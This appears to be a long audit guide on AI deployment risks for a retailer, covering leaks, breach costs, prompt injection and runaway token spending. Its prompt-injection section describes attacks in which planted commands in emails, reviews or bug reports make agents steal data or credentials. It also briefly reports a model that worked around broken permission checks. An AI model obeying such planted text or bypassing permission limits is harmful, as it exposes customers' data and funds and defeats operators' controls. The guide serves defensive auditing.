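Regular access reviews under the information security policy should have revealed the open folder. The AI framework should also have required such a review before anyone connected the assistant to the folder. The auditor should therefore report two findings with different owners. If only the AI team receives a finding, it may block questions about salaries but leave the disciplinary files open.

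Small changes to the facts would move the fault:

| What the auditor finds | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| The folder was open to all staff, and the assistant followed its permissions | The permissions |
| Only personnel could open the folder, but the assistant searched with full access for everyone | The assistant |
| Personnel closed the folder on Monday, but the index used the old permissions until Friday | The updating of the index |
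| A manager had copied the salaries into an open team folder | The handling of copies |

A permission check that runs every time will still let the wrong people see a file if the file's permissions are wrong, so the check alone isn't enough to give the assistant a coverage level of 3. To test the permissions, the auditor can take a random sample of fifty sensitive files and compare who can open each one with who should be able to. One file with wrong permissions is an exception to correct, but ten would mean the design has failed.

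Before launch, someone should also query the assistant from the account of a new employee with the least access and ask about salaries, redundancies, passports and grievances. This test takes an afternoon and would have found the spreadsheet.

### How often data leaks

Nobody counts every leak through an AI system, and most available figures come from companies that sell protection against leaks, such as Verizon and Netskope.

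Verizon found that 45% of employees used AI on their work devices at least once every 15 days, with or without approval, up from 15% a year earlier. Its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), presents the 45% as use of unapproved "shadow AI". An auditor who relied on the press release would overstate unapproved use.

The figures for personal accounts also differ. In Verizon's data, 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts, down from 72%, while Netskope's figure was 47%, down from 78%. The two datasets cover nearly the same twelve months, so the gap probably comes from differences in customers or definitions, and neither figure can replace the retailer's own logs.

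Netskope counted an average of 223 violations of data rules in AI tools per organisation each month, committed by 3% of AI users. The top quarter of organisations averaged 2,100. Violations doubled over the year, but prompts rose sixfold, from 3,000 to 18,000 a month, so detected violations per prompt fell by about two thirds. Netskope suspects that many leaks go undetected, since half the organisations had no enforceable data rules for AI tools. The share of prompts that are harmless may also have grown, and the figures don't show how much each factor contributed to the fall.

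A violation means that software detected forbidden content being sent to an AI tool. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if it confirms that an unauthorised party obtained the data. Surveys use looser measures. In the one for Netskope, 39% of respondents reported a near miss in which an AI system unintentionally exposed sensitive data. Data exposure was the top concern in Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025), a survey that Google commissioned, but concern about leaks is weak evidence of how often they happen.

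### What a breach costs

The most widely quoted cost figures come from IBM's annual Cost of a Data Breach Report. For the 2026 edition, the research firm Ponemon Institute studied 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. It conducted 3,558 interviews in 16 countries and regions, according to ComplexDiscovery. IBM paid for the study, analysed the results and sells some of the products that the findings favour.

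The average breach in IBM's 2026 *Cost of a Data Breach Report* cost $4.99 million, the most in the report's 21 editions. Breaches involving shadow AI averaged $5.39 million. Shadow AI incidents affected 43% of the organisations studied, up from 20% in the previous edition. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the same figures.

The overall average includes the shadow AI cases, so comparing the two averages understates the difference. If shadow AI was involved in 43% of the breaches behind the overall average, the remaining breaches cost (4.99 − 0.43 × 5.39)/0.57, or about $4.69 million each, which is $0.70 million less than the shadow AI breaches. Shadow AI may not be the cause, because large companies probably have both more unapproved tools and costlier breaches.

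The 43% also includes organisations that lost no data, since only 49% of the shadow AI incidents led to loss or compromise of data. That is about 21% of the organisations if each had one such incident. All the organisations surveyed had already suffered a breach of some kind, so the share among organisations in general is unknown. Ponemon also draws a new sample each year, so the rise from 20% doesn't show what happened at any particular company.

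ComplexDiscovery lists further limits acknowledged in the study. Ponemon chose the organisations by judgment, so margins of error do not apply, and it believes the selection favours those with mature security programmes. It estimated costs from interviews rather than accounting records. It did not test whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that agreed.

The figures for particular attacks deserve even more caution. IBM puts the average cost of a model inversion attack at $6.07 million, the highest of any type of attack on AI systems. But only 21% of the organisations, about 126, reported an attack on an AI model or application. Across at least seven types of attack, that is an average of at most eighteen cases per type, so one very expensive breach could change the ranking.

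IBM found that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for their AI systems. However, most organisations in the whole sample also lacked such controls, with only 40% applying them to AI models and data. If both figures measure the same thing, about 32% of organisations without the controls had an AI-related breach, compared with 4% of those with them. This difference may be overstated, because a company whose AI system has just been breached is more likely to judge its controls improper.

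Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* (2026) reports a much larger sum from a study for DTEX, another security vendor. Insider incidents cost the average business $19.5 million in a year. The article attributes 53% of this, or $10.3 million, to negligence driven by shadow AI, but that amount also covers employees ignoring IT warnings or pressing the wrong button, so shadow AI accounts for an unknown part of it. Ponemon conducted this study too, so it is not fully independent support for IBM's findings.

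The retailer can't work out its expected annual loss from these averages. That loss is the probability of a breach multiplied by its cost, and IBM's study can't be used to estimate the probability because every organisation in it had been breached. The auditor can start instead from the retailer's own exposure, such as how many customers' details are in the logs and how many staff can read them.

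## Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker gets the system itself to do the damage, whereas most of the leaks above happen because someone set a permission wrongly or pasted text into the wrong window.

OpenAI defines a direct injection as a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In an indirect injection, the user asks an ordinary question and is the victim. The attacker has no access to the assistant but writes something it will later read, such as a product review, an email or a job application.

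### Jailbreaking and data poisoning

Jailbreaking means persuading a model to break its provider's rules, for example by explaining how to make a weapon. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) distinguishes it from prompt injection, a term Willison coined in 2022 for attacks on products that mix trusted and untrusted text. Developers who confuse the two tend to ignore prompt injection because they think the worst result is an offensive reply that embarrasses the model's provider.

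Governance documents also conflate the two. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, puts both under "misuse", along with deepfakes and shadow AI. Misuse accounts for 81 of the 133 incidents that Huwyler classified (61%), but readers can't tell from that total how many were injections. The heading also wrongly suggests that users are to blame. A framework that treats injection as misuse may respond with an acceptable use policy, which won't stop an outside attacker.

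Data poisoning corrupts the material from which a model learns. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025) places it in the training stage, whereas prompt injection threatens systems already in use. Fixing a poisoned model requires retraining or replacing it, but a command planted in a product review stops working once the retailer deletes the review, unless the assistant has copied the command into a memory that lasts between conversations.

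### The comparison with SQL injection

Many programs use SQL to query databases. A carelessly built website pastes a visitor's text directly into its query, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

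A language model has no separation between its instructions and outside text, because both reach it as a single sequence of tokens. Developers can train the model to give some parts of the sequence less weight, or they can mark where outside text begins and ends. Both measures make the model less likely to follow a planted command, but neither rules it out.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares the two attacks. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, wrote it after noticing that many web security specialists assume the attacks are alike. Those who do will expect a complete fix for prompt injection.

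David C instead calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. David C argues that programmers can't repair a language model the way they can repair an ordinary confused deputy, so organisations can only make attacks less likely and less harmful. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable. An auditor who finds prompt injection marked "closed" in the retailer's risk register should therefore report the entry, even if the retailer has bought a good filter.

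### What the system can reach

The harm a planted command can do depends on the system's tools, so David C advises planning for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. For the retailer's assistant, the worst case is paying out as much money as the payment software will release.

According to Willison, a system is exposed to data theft if it combines access to private data, contact with untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker who controls some of the content can then tell the model to fetch the data and send it. Removing any one of the three conditions stops this kind of theft, even if the model still follows the attacker's command.

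An auditor can apply the test to a system diagram by marking every input that an outsider can write to, every store of private data and every route information can leave by. The system fails if a single model or a chain of models connects all three. In a chain, one agent may read a hostile email and pass a summary to another that can open the customer database. Outward routes are the easiest to miss. Willison points out that any tool that makes a web request, loads an image or even shows a link can carry data out.

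Suppose the retailer's customers sign in before asking about an order. The retailer then lets the assistant read and answer the customer-service mailbox as well.

| Condition | Website chat only | With the mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The signed-in customer's own orders | Every customer's complaints and addresses |
| Untrusted content | Chat messages and product reviews | The same, plus email from anyone |
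| Outward channel | Replies to the signed-in customer | Email to any address |
| Exposed to data theft? | No, if two limits hold | Yes |

The website version depends on two limits. Software restricts the order lookup to the signed-in customer, and the chat window doesn't load external images or show external links. If the lookup accepts any order number, the website version fails too, because a hostile customer can get a stranger's address in an ordinary reply.

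For the mailbox, the retailer could let the assistant write only drafts, which a colleague sends. Limiting replies to the original sender would still leave a risk, because the sender may be the attacker. David C favours a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule, an assistant that opens a customer's email could see that customer's orders but no one else's. The retailer would also have to check that the email came from the customer, since senders can forge addresses.

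Willison's test covers data theft, so a system can pass it and still lose money. An attacker who wants refunds needs neither private data nor an outward message. The "Rule of Two" from Meta's security researchers, which AgentWiki lists alongside the test, extends the outward channel to include any action that changes something, and requires human supervision for an agent with all three properties. By that standard, the retailer's assistant needed supervision before it got the mailbox, because it reads strangers' text, sees private orders and pays refunds.

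### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's emails, files and chats. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a vulnerability in it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

The cause was the combination Willison describes. Copilot could retrieve an email from an outsider along with internal documents, treat text in the email as an instruction, and produce a reply that sent information to an outside address. The victim didn't have to click anything, or even open the email. An attacker could potentially reach whatever Copilot could retrieve for that employee, which at many companies is far more than the employee ever looks at.

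Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported that it had affected no customers. Because customers had nothing to install, their auditors have no patch record to inspect. An auditor can still ask Microsoft for written confirmation, check whether the organisation lets Copilot retrieve external email, and review which files each employee can open.

Willison lists seventeen cases like EchoLeak between April 2023 and June 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Slack and others. The vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave. They mostly did not change the model's tendency to follow planted commands, so the same product can leak data again if a new channel opens.

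### Incidents in 2026

In an attack on Cline, an AI coding tool, someone put a command in the title of a bug report, and an AI bot that sorted the reports followed it. The attack ended with stolen publishing credentials and the release of a malicious software package, according to AgentWiki, which cites a post by Willison from March. The bot met all three conditions because it held secret credentials, read text from strangers and could run commands.

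In a December case, the prompt injection came from a supplier, Alibaba Cloud. A developer found that ordinary queries made through its official command-line tool returned errors that contained instructions for the AI agent sending the queries to provide details including the computer's login name, the address of the code repository, and the agent's task and tools. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the company called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop returning such messages as prompts. The developer did not provide the information, and there is no evidence that anyone's agent did.

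The developer also confirmed that the connection had a valid certificate, so a check on the sender's identity would have passed even though the content was not safe to follow. The auditor should mark replies from a supplier's tools as untrusted content on a system diagram, however reputable the supplier is.

Other reports describe demonstrations by researchers. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July, one of them through an agent's stored memory. The teams proved that the flaws existed, but not that criminals had used them. The small number of confirmed attacks is only mildly reassuring, because an agent can carry out a planted command and then give its user a normal answer.

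### Controls that can prevent harm

Least privilege means giving a system only the access its task requires. It is the most dependable control because it doesn't rely on the model's judgment. If the assistant has no tool for sending email, no command can make it send one. To test a limit, the auditor can bypass the model and send requests straight to the refund software, first one for £200 and then forty for £49. If the software refuses both, the limit holds even when a product review contains injected instructions.

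The limit has to be enforced where the agent can't change it. Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card, the report of tests that a developer publishes with a new model, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had occasionally worked around broken permission checks while trying to finish a user's task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs and without any attacker, but an attacker could exploit the same weakness.

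Keeping untrusted content away from the model that acts can also prevent harm, if the separation is built into the software. David C points to a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. Another, which has no tools, reads the outside text and returns the information the plan needs, such as a delivery date. Ordinary software carries out the plan and checks where each piece of information may go. A hostile email can still supply a false date, but it can't add a refund to the plan. The design suits tasks with predictable steps and is much less useful when the user asks the system to follow whatever instructions are in an email.

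Human confirmation prevents harm only if the person understands what they are approving. OpenAI's Safe Url feature shows users the exact information the system is about to send to a third party and blocks the transfer unless they agree, according to Blockchain News. Ordinary software should generate such a notice rather than the model, because an attacker who controls the model can also control its description of the action.

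People who approve dozens of harmless actions a day soon stop reading the requests, so the retailer should require confirmation only for a few serious actions, such as sending customer data outside or deleting records. Some products have reduced the number of requests by using software to make the decision. The default setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, uses a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) to block potentially dangerous actions. This may well work better than approval by an inattentive employee, but it is a filter, and the auditor should not record it as human approval.

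### Controls that only lower the odds

Marking outside text as data makes a model less likely to follow commands in it. David C cites Microsoft research on several ways of doing this, and even simple tags around the text can help. Telling the model in the system prompt to ignore commands in documents is a similar measure. These measures cost little and the retailer should use them, but none of them justifies giving the assistant more access.

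Filters check inputs for hostile text or outputs for dangerous actions. The weakest block a list of known phrases, and David C warns that an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. Filters built on models do better. Vendors commonly advertise that theirs catch 95% of attacks, but Willison calls that a failing grade in web security. At that rate, an attacker who tries twenty times would expect one attempt to get through.

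Anthropic filters both incoming text and outgoing actions, so an attack has to get past two filters. If each filter misses 5% of attacks and the misses are unrelated, 0.25% of attacks get past both. The true figure could be anywhere up to 5%, because an attack that gets past one filter may also get past the other. The auditor should ask for the measured miss rate of the two filters together, and for the number of legitimate messages they block, because staff will eventually switch off a filter that blocks too many.

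### Logging and response

Investigators need logs to establish what an attack did, although logs don't prevent one. David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, which could include the model's full input and output and every tool use. Failed tool requests deserve particular attention, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get a command right. The customer's chat transcript is not enough, because it may omit the tool requests behind it. Complete logs also increase the amount of personal data that could leak, so they need the same access limits and deletion dates as other transcripts.

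The auditor can test detection by staging several harmless, failed injection attempts without warning the team that watches the logs, then timing how long it takes someone to ask about them. If nobody has asked after two weeks, the retailer is storing logs without monitoring them.

Once staff find an injection, they should be able to switch off the affected tool without shutting down the whole assistant. They then cancel any passwords or keys the system could reach, because stolen credentials keep working after the tool is off. They also have to remove the planted text from every index and stored memory, and search the logs for other conversations that retrieved it. A rehearsal will show whether the people on duty outside working hours have the authority and access to do this.

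### Why a 1% failure rate is weak comfort

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At *p* = 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for the same chance, which a script can easily make.

Real attempts aren't independent, meaning that they don't all have the same 1% chance regardless of how the others went. Attackers learn from failure, which raises their chances, but every attack fails on some tasks, which lowers the overall success rate. VentureBeat reported that in tests of Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a computer screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% after 200 attempts. Independent attempts would have reached 78.6% by about the eighth.

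The formula also describes one attacker who keeps trying, but some attackers prefer to try many targets once each. If someone sends the same hostile email to 1,000 inboxes read by AI assistants, and each assistant has a 1% chance of following its command, an average of ten inboxes will be compromised, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

### Measured rates in 2026

Developers now publish success rates for attacks on their models, but the tests differ too much to rank the models reliably by these figures. VentureBeat has also reported on Anthropic's tests of agents that use a web browser.

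| Model and test | Safeguards against injection | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | None specific to injection | 1 | 0.1% | Anthropic |
| The same | None specific to injection | 15 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | None specific to injection | 15 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's indirect tests | Not stated | Average per attack | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
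| Claude Opus 4.8, web browser | Off | 1 | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| The same | On | 1 | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control | Off | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| The same | On | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding | Off | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |

The security company Gray Swan built its benchmark with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. It contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, in 37 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and screen control. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models. Most of the attacks that succeeded against Fable 5.1 involved screen control.

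The setting can matter more than the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in restricted coding, but when it controlled a screen, most attacks succeeded after repeated attempts. The same model can also get different results on the same benchmark. Anthropic's earlier system card for Opus 5 reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder, compared with 4.8% in September. Between the two results, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the testers began letting an older model answer some requests, as it does in Anthropic's products. Either change could explain the rise.

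An auditor who tests only direct attacks, by typing commands into the chat box, learns little because a model may be far more vulnerable to indirect ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, roughly 75 times the rate. TechRepublic notes that these rates come from OpenAI's test environments and are not the odds of a breach at a company that uses the model.

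The success rate of prompt injection also depends on the attacker's skill. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find injections automatically, then compared it with human testers on the same kind of indirect attack. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, and the human testers succeeded in 13%. A week of human testing that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence that a system is secure than it used to be.

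Newer models are usually, but not always, more resistant to prompt injection. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises research which found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. The researchers write that Anthropic disclosed this, but quietly and under a reassuring headline. Auditors should read the results for the setting they care about instead of the summary.

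As with hallucination, the retailer still has to test its own assistant. The red team should count both how often the model tried to follow a planted command and how often the action went through. Suppose the model tries to pay a forbidden refund in 6 of the red team's 300 attempts, and the payment software blocks all six. The model failed 2% of the time, but the refund control held, so that control can reach coverage level 4. If the retailer had relied only on the model to refuse, six refunds would have been paid.

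Even if the model had never tried to follow such commands in the test, its true rate of following them could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of three. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The test would also cover only the kinds of attack that the testers thought of.

### Whether the problem can be solved

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and David C reached a similar conclusion that month. In 2026, Anthropic reported that no attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. The Decoder suggested that the model might have solved the problem for browsers. Schneier on Security made a more modest claim in its title, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

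The two sides partly mean different things by "solved". A parameterised query stops SQL injection whatever the attacker types, because of how the database works. Anthropic's zero covers known attacks in known scenarios, and someone may find a new attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

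Still, the improvement is large enough to matter, even though the theory hasn't changed. Many accepted security measures, including spam filters and fraud checks, work only most of the time. If the worst outcome is an odd reply or a £49 refund, a model that resists 99.9% of attempts may be good enough.

The argument for containment is much stronger when an assistant can reach every customer's records, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and the retailer may not find out for months. Limits on access also keep working when the provider replaces the model. They make the assistant somewhat less convenient, since one that can't email strangers will sometimes have to pass a task to a colleague.

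## Runaway costs

Restricting what an assistant can access does not limit how often it calls the model, and the retailer pays for every call. The bill becomes a runaway cost if it exceeds the approved limit before anyone stops the calls.

A large bill alone doesn't prove a runaway cost. Suppose a retailer approves £3,000 a month for its website assistant, and the November bill comes to £9,000. If management had already raised the limit for the Christmas season, the increase is planned growth. If usage was normal but the provider tripled its prices, the retailer needs a contract that requires notice of price changes. A cap in pounds would still have limited the bill, unlike a cap in tokens. Poor value for money is a separate problem, since an assistant can stay within £3,000 a month without being useful. The auditor therefore needs the approved limit, its approval date, the token counts and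 the price list before calling the £9,000 a runaway cost.

### Why agents surprise budgets

The bill for a language-model system is roughly

spend = requests × steps × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price).

Here a request is one task from a user, a step is one call to the model, and token figures are averages per step.

Suppose 2,000 customers a day each ask the retailer's assistant one question, and it answers in a single step, reading 5,000 tokens and writing 300. At illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, this costs 2,000 × ($0.015 + $0.0045) = $39 a day. The retailer then turns the assistant into an agent that takes 20 steps per question, reading an average of 15,000 tokens and writing 300 at each step. The same 2,000 questions now cost 2,000 × 20 × ($0.045 + $0.0045) = $1,980 a day. A budget based on customer numbers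 would not have included any of this increase. EY gives a similar comparison for one customer-service interaction, which cost $0.04 as a simple chat in 2023 and $1.20 as an agent's workflow in 2026.

Input tokens also rise with the number of steps, because the software resends an agent's growing history as it does a long conversation. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, step *k* uses 2,000*k* input tokens, and *n* steps use 1,000*n*(*n* + 1) in total. Fifty steps use 2.55 million input tokens, which cost $7.65 at $3 per million. Five hundred steps use 250.5 million and cost $751.50, about 98 times as much for ten times the steps.

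Two common measures, caching and context limits, change this result. With caching, the provider stores text it has already processed and charges less to read it again. On Amazon's cloud service, the cached price is a tenth of the normal input price, according to The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*. With a context limit, the software drops or summarises old history, for example by keeping only the latest 40,000 tokens.

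| Input cost at $3 per million tokens | 50 steps | 500 steps | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole history resent at full price | $7.65 | $751.50 | 98 times |
| Earlier history cached at a tenth of the price | $1.04 | $77.85 | 75 times |
| History limited to 40,000 tokens, no caching | $4.86 | $58.86 | 12 times |

Caching makes every task cheaper, but a long task still costs far more per step than a short one. The context limit makes the cost grow in proportion to the number of steps once the history reaches 40,000 tokens, but an agent that loses its early history may repeat work. The caching figures assume that the stored text never expires and costs nothing to store. If an agent waits an hour for the courier to reply, its cache may expire, and the whole history would then be billed at full price again.

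The $3 price is modest for a leading model. TechRadar's *Tokenmaxxing* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At that input price, the 500 steps would cost $2,505 for input alone without caching.

### Four causes

**Loops and retries.** A model given a faulty task keeps running and adding charges, whereas faulty code usually crashes and so alerts someone to the fault. The Next Web's examples are a loop that repeatedly sends the same prompt and a job mistakenly run on a whole catalogue instead of a sample. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, was out at dinner when he caught an agent wasting about that amount over a weekend. The sum is small, but the agent was stopped only because he happened to look.

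**Long context and long reasoning.** Providers bill for everything an agent reads, whether or not it is useful. Convective's *5 Ways Sloppy Code Inflates Your AI Bill* describes an experiment by Giles Edwards-Alexander of the consultancy Thoughtworks, who split a 17,155-line code file into smaller files. The split cut the input an agent needed to make the same change from 159,564 tokens to 27,360. Reasoning adds to the output cost, because many models write pages of working before they answer, and providers bill that working as output. At Fable 5's price, 20,000 tokens of reasoning cost $1, however short the answer is.

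**Uncontrolled adoption by staff** can push spending over budget even when each request is sensible. Some employers made this more likely by rewarding use. Landymore (2026) reports in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* that Amazon ranked staff by token use and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. Amazon scrapped its ranking after employees inflated their token counts to climb it. Landymore also cites a New York Times report of one employee who spent over $150,000 on tokens in a month.

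**Abuse by outsiders.** An API key tells the provider which account to bill, so anyone who steals the retailer's key can spend the retailer's money. An attacker may not need a key if the assistant is open to the public. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes "denial of wallet", in which an attacker sends so many requests to a pay-per-use service that its owner can't afford the bill. The entry also covers floods of requests that make a service unavailable and attempts to copy a model by collecting its answers, so a control listed under "unbounded consumption" may not address costs.

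Unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth in the 2026 edition of OWASP's ranking. OWASP attributed the rise to the resources and costs needed to tackle the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The security company Invicti notes that the new entry stresses the resources that reasoning models consume and cost asymmetry, which means that an attacker can type a short, free question that costs the owner a dollar to answer.

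### Overruns at Amazon and Uber

Amazon used Claude to match author records to product listings in its store. The job cost $1.8 million, which was 860% over budget. The overrun took five months to spot, and the deployment then failed. It came up at an internal meeting along with two smaller overruns, about $541,000 on a financial auditing tool and $134,000 on a system meant to speed up deliveries. The Financial Times first reported the cases, which The Next Web summarises. Amazon replied that a few isolated examples do not reflect how its teams work, and the sums are trivial for a company of its size.

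If the $1.8 million is the job's whole cost, its budget was about $188,000. The job would have used this up in a little over two weeks if the spending was even over the five months, so a hard cap at the budget could have saved about $1.6 million. The Next Web blames the delay partly on monthly invoices. Monthly invoicing might explain a delay of four or five weeks, but Amazon had presumably received several invoices by the fifth month. It seems more likely that nobody could connect the total to this job, or that nobody was assigned to do so. Amazon's engineers are now building automated limits on project spending.

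Uber's staff used up the company's 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, after the company ranked teams by how much they used the tools (Fortune, 2026). Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to link their use to more useful features for customers. His complaint is about value for money and would apply even if Uber had stayed within its budget.

Uber then limited every employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, a spokesperson told Bloomberg (*Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, 2026). The limit would have held the employee who spent $150,000 to 1% of that sum. But it applies per person and per tool, and the article includes no mention of a limit on total spending. Under such a rule, a company with 1,000 programmers who each use two tools could still spend $3 million a month.

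In August Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, wrote that costs had fallen while four times as many employees used the most advanced tools. Naga credited caching, a different default model and letting engineers see their own hourly costs. Naga also said that Uber had not restricted access, which is hard to reconcile with the caps it had confirmed two months earlier. Rogelberg (2026) points out in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that Naga did not say whether Uber's use of computing had risen or fallen.

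Landymore repeats a report that an unnamed company spent $500 million on Claude in one month. This is the most dramatic figure in circulation, but it is much weaker evidence. An auditor can learn nothing from it without knowing the company, its budget or the cause of the spending.

### The shift from seats to usage

Businesses have long bought much of their software by the seat, at a fixed price per user. Two hundred seats at £25 each cost £5,000 a month, however much staff use the software. Under usage pricing, the supplier charges for tokens, so the buyer bears the risk of heavy use.

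According to TechInformed, a working group of the FinOps Foundation, an association for people who manage spending on cloud services and other technology, concluded that this model "defies easy budgeting with traditional tools". The group cites opaque bills, purchases by individual developers, and prices that vary with the AI model and how it is used. It advises companies to list their provider accounts and API keys, tag usage, and measure the cost per query, user or workflow.

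Spending on tokens has risen even as the price per token has fallen. Rogelberg cites the consultancy Bain, which found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%. Buying 5.5 times as many tokens at half the price multiplies spending by 2.75. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Poor AI governance is driving hidden costs* advises boards that receive a chart of falling unit costs to ask for total spending instead.

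EY (2026) commissioned a survey of 534 senior leaders in the United States. Among those whose organisations invest in AI, 82% reported concern about token costs, but only 64% said their organisation monitored usage and had clear budget limits. The same share that reported concern expected per-seat pricing to matter less within five years. EY advises companies on these problems. Despite their concern about costs, 98% of respondents reported a positive return on their AI investments.

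The survey also contains evidence against a general crisis. A year earlier, 35% of leaders had expected to be spending at least $10 million on AI by the time of the survey, but only 23% were. Individual projects can still overrun badly when companies as a whole spend less than they planned. In Britain, more than eight in ten IT leaders polled by the software company Asana had faced unplanned increases in AI costs within a year (IT Pro's *IT leaders are being stung by "unexpected" AI costs*). Such increases could result from a price rise or a popular product, so this figure doesn't measure how often costs run out of control. More directly useful to an auditor is KPMG's finding that 42% of British business leaders had only partial visibility of their AI spending, according to IT Pro's *UK business leaders have a 'limited understanding' of AI usage costs*.

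Specialists in technology spending have quickly taken on AI costs. In the FinOps Foundation's *State of FinOps 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,192 respondents released on 19 February, 98% managed AI spending, up from 63% in 2025 and 31% in 2024. The question covered both current work and the next twelve months, so some of the 98% may only have plans. The respondents also belong to organisations that already have people working on technology costs, which many companies don't. They most wanted their software to provide detailed monitoring of AI spending, down to tokens and requests, which suggests that many of them can't yet break down their AI bills.

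### Controls that stop spending and controls that report it

| Control | What happens when spending is too high | Does it stop the spending? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | Software refuses further requests | Yes, after a delay |
| Step or time limit | Software ends the task | Yes, for that task |
| Rate limit | Requests above a set number per minute wait or fail | No, but it limits the speed |
| Separate key for each team | Staff can see whose spending it is and switch off one key | Only if someone does so |
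| Alert | Someone receives a message | Only if that person acts |
| Monthly invoice | Finance sees the total weeks later | No |

A hard cap is the only one of these controls that limits total spending regardless of the cause. The auditor has to check that the cap actually stops spending, because some cloud services use the word "budget" for a setting that only sends an email. The auditor should also check who can raise or remove the cap, since it gives little protection if an attacker can change it. OWASP's references include a security incident at the software company Sourcegraph that involved manipulation of API limits.

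Step limits suit agents because an agent's costs grow fastest with the number of steps. In the example above, a limit of 50 steps caps each task at $7.65. But a thousand such tasks still cost $7,650, and an agent that can start other agents may bypass the limit. If an agent uses each of its 50 steps to start another agent with its own 50-step limit, a single request can lead to 2,550 steps.

A rate limit should come with an estimate of the spending it allows. Ten requests a minute is 14,400 a day, which at EY's figures costs $576 for simple chats and $17,280 for agents' workflows. A limit that engineers set for a chatbot may therefore be useless for controlling costs a year later, if the product now runs agents.

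With an alert, the loss depends on how fast someone responds. Suppose an agent spends $100 an hour and passes its limit at noon on Friday. The usage data takes six hours to update, so the alert arrives at 6 p.m., and someone reads it at 9 a.m. on Monday. By then the agent has spent $6,900 over its limit. One respondent to the FinOps survey dismissed dashboards for the same reason, as "table stakes of yesterday". Another, at a technology company, admitted to limiting guardrails to avoid slowing innovation. Management may reasonably choose that, but it should record the choice and the largest loss it will accept.

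### When a cap stops a service people need

A hard cap can do more harm than the bill it prevents. If the retailer's assistant shuts down on the busiest shopping day of the year because it has reached £300, the lost sales may exceed any saving. A shutdown at a hospital or on an emergency line would be worse still. An attacker could also trigger the cap deliberately by sending junk requests until the assistant stops serving real customers.

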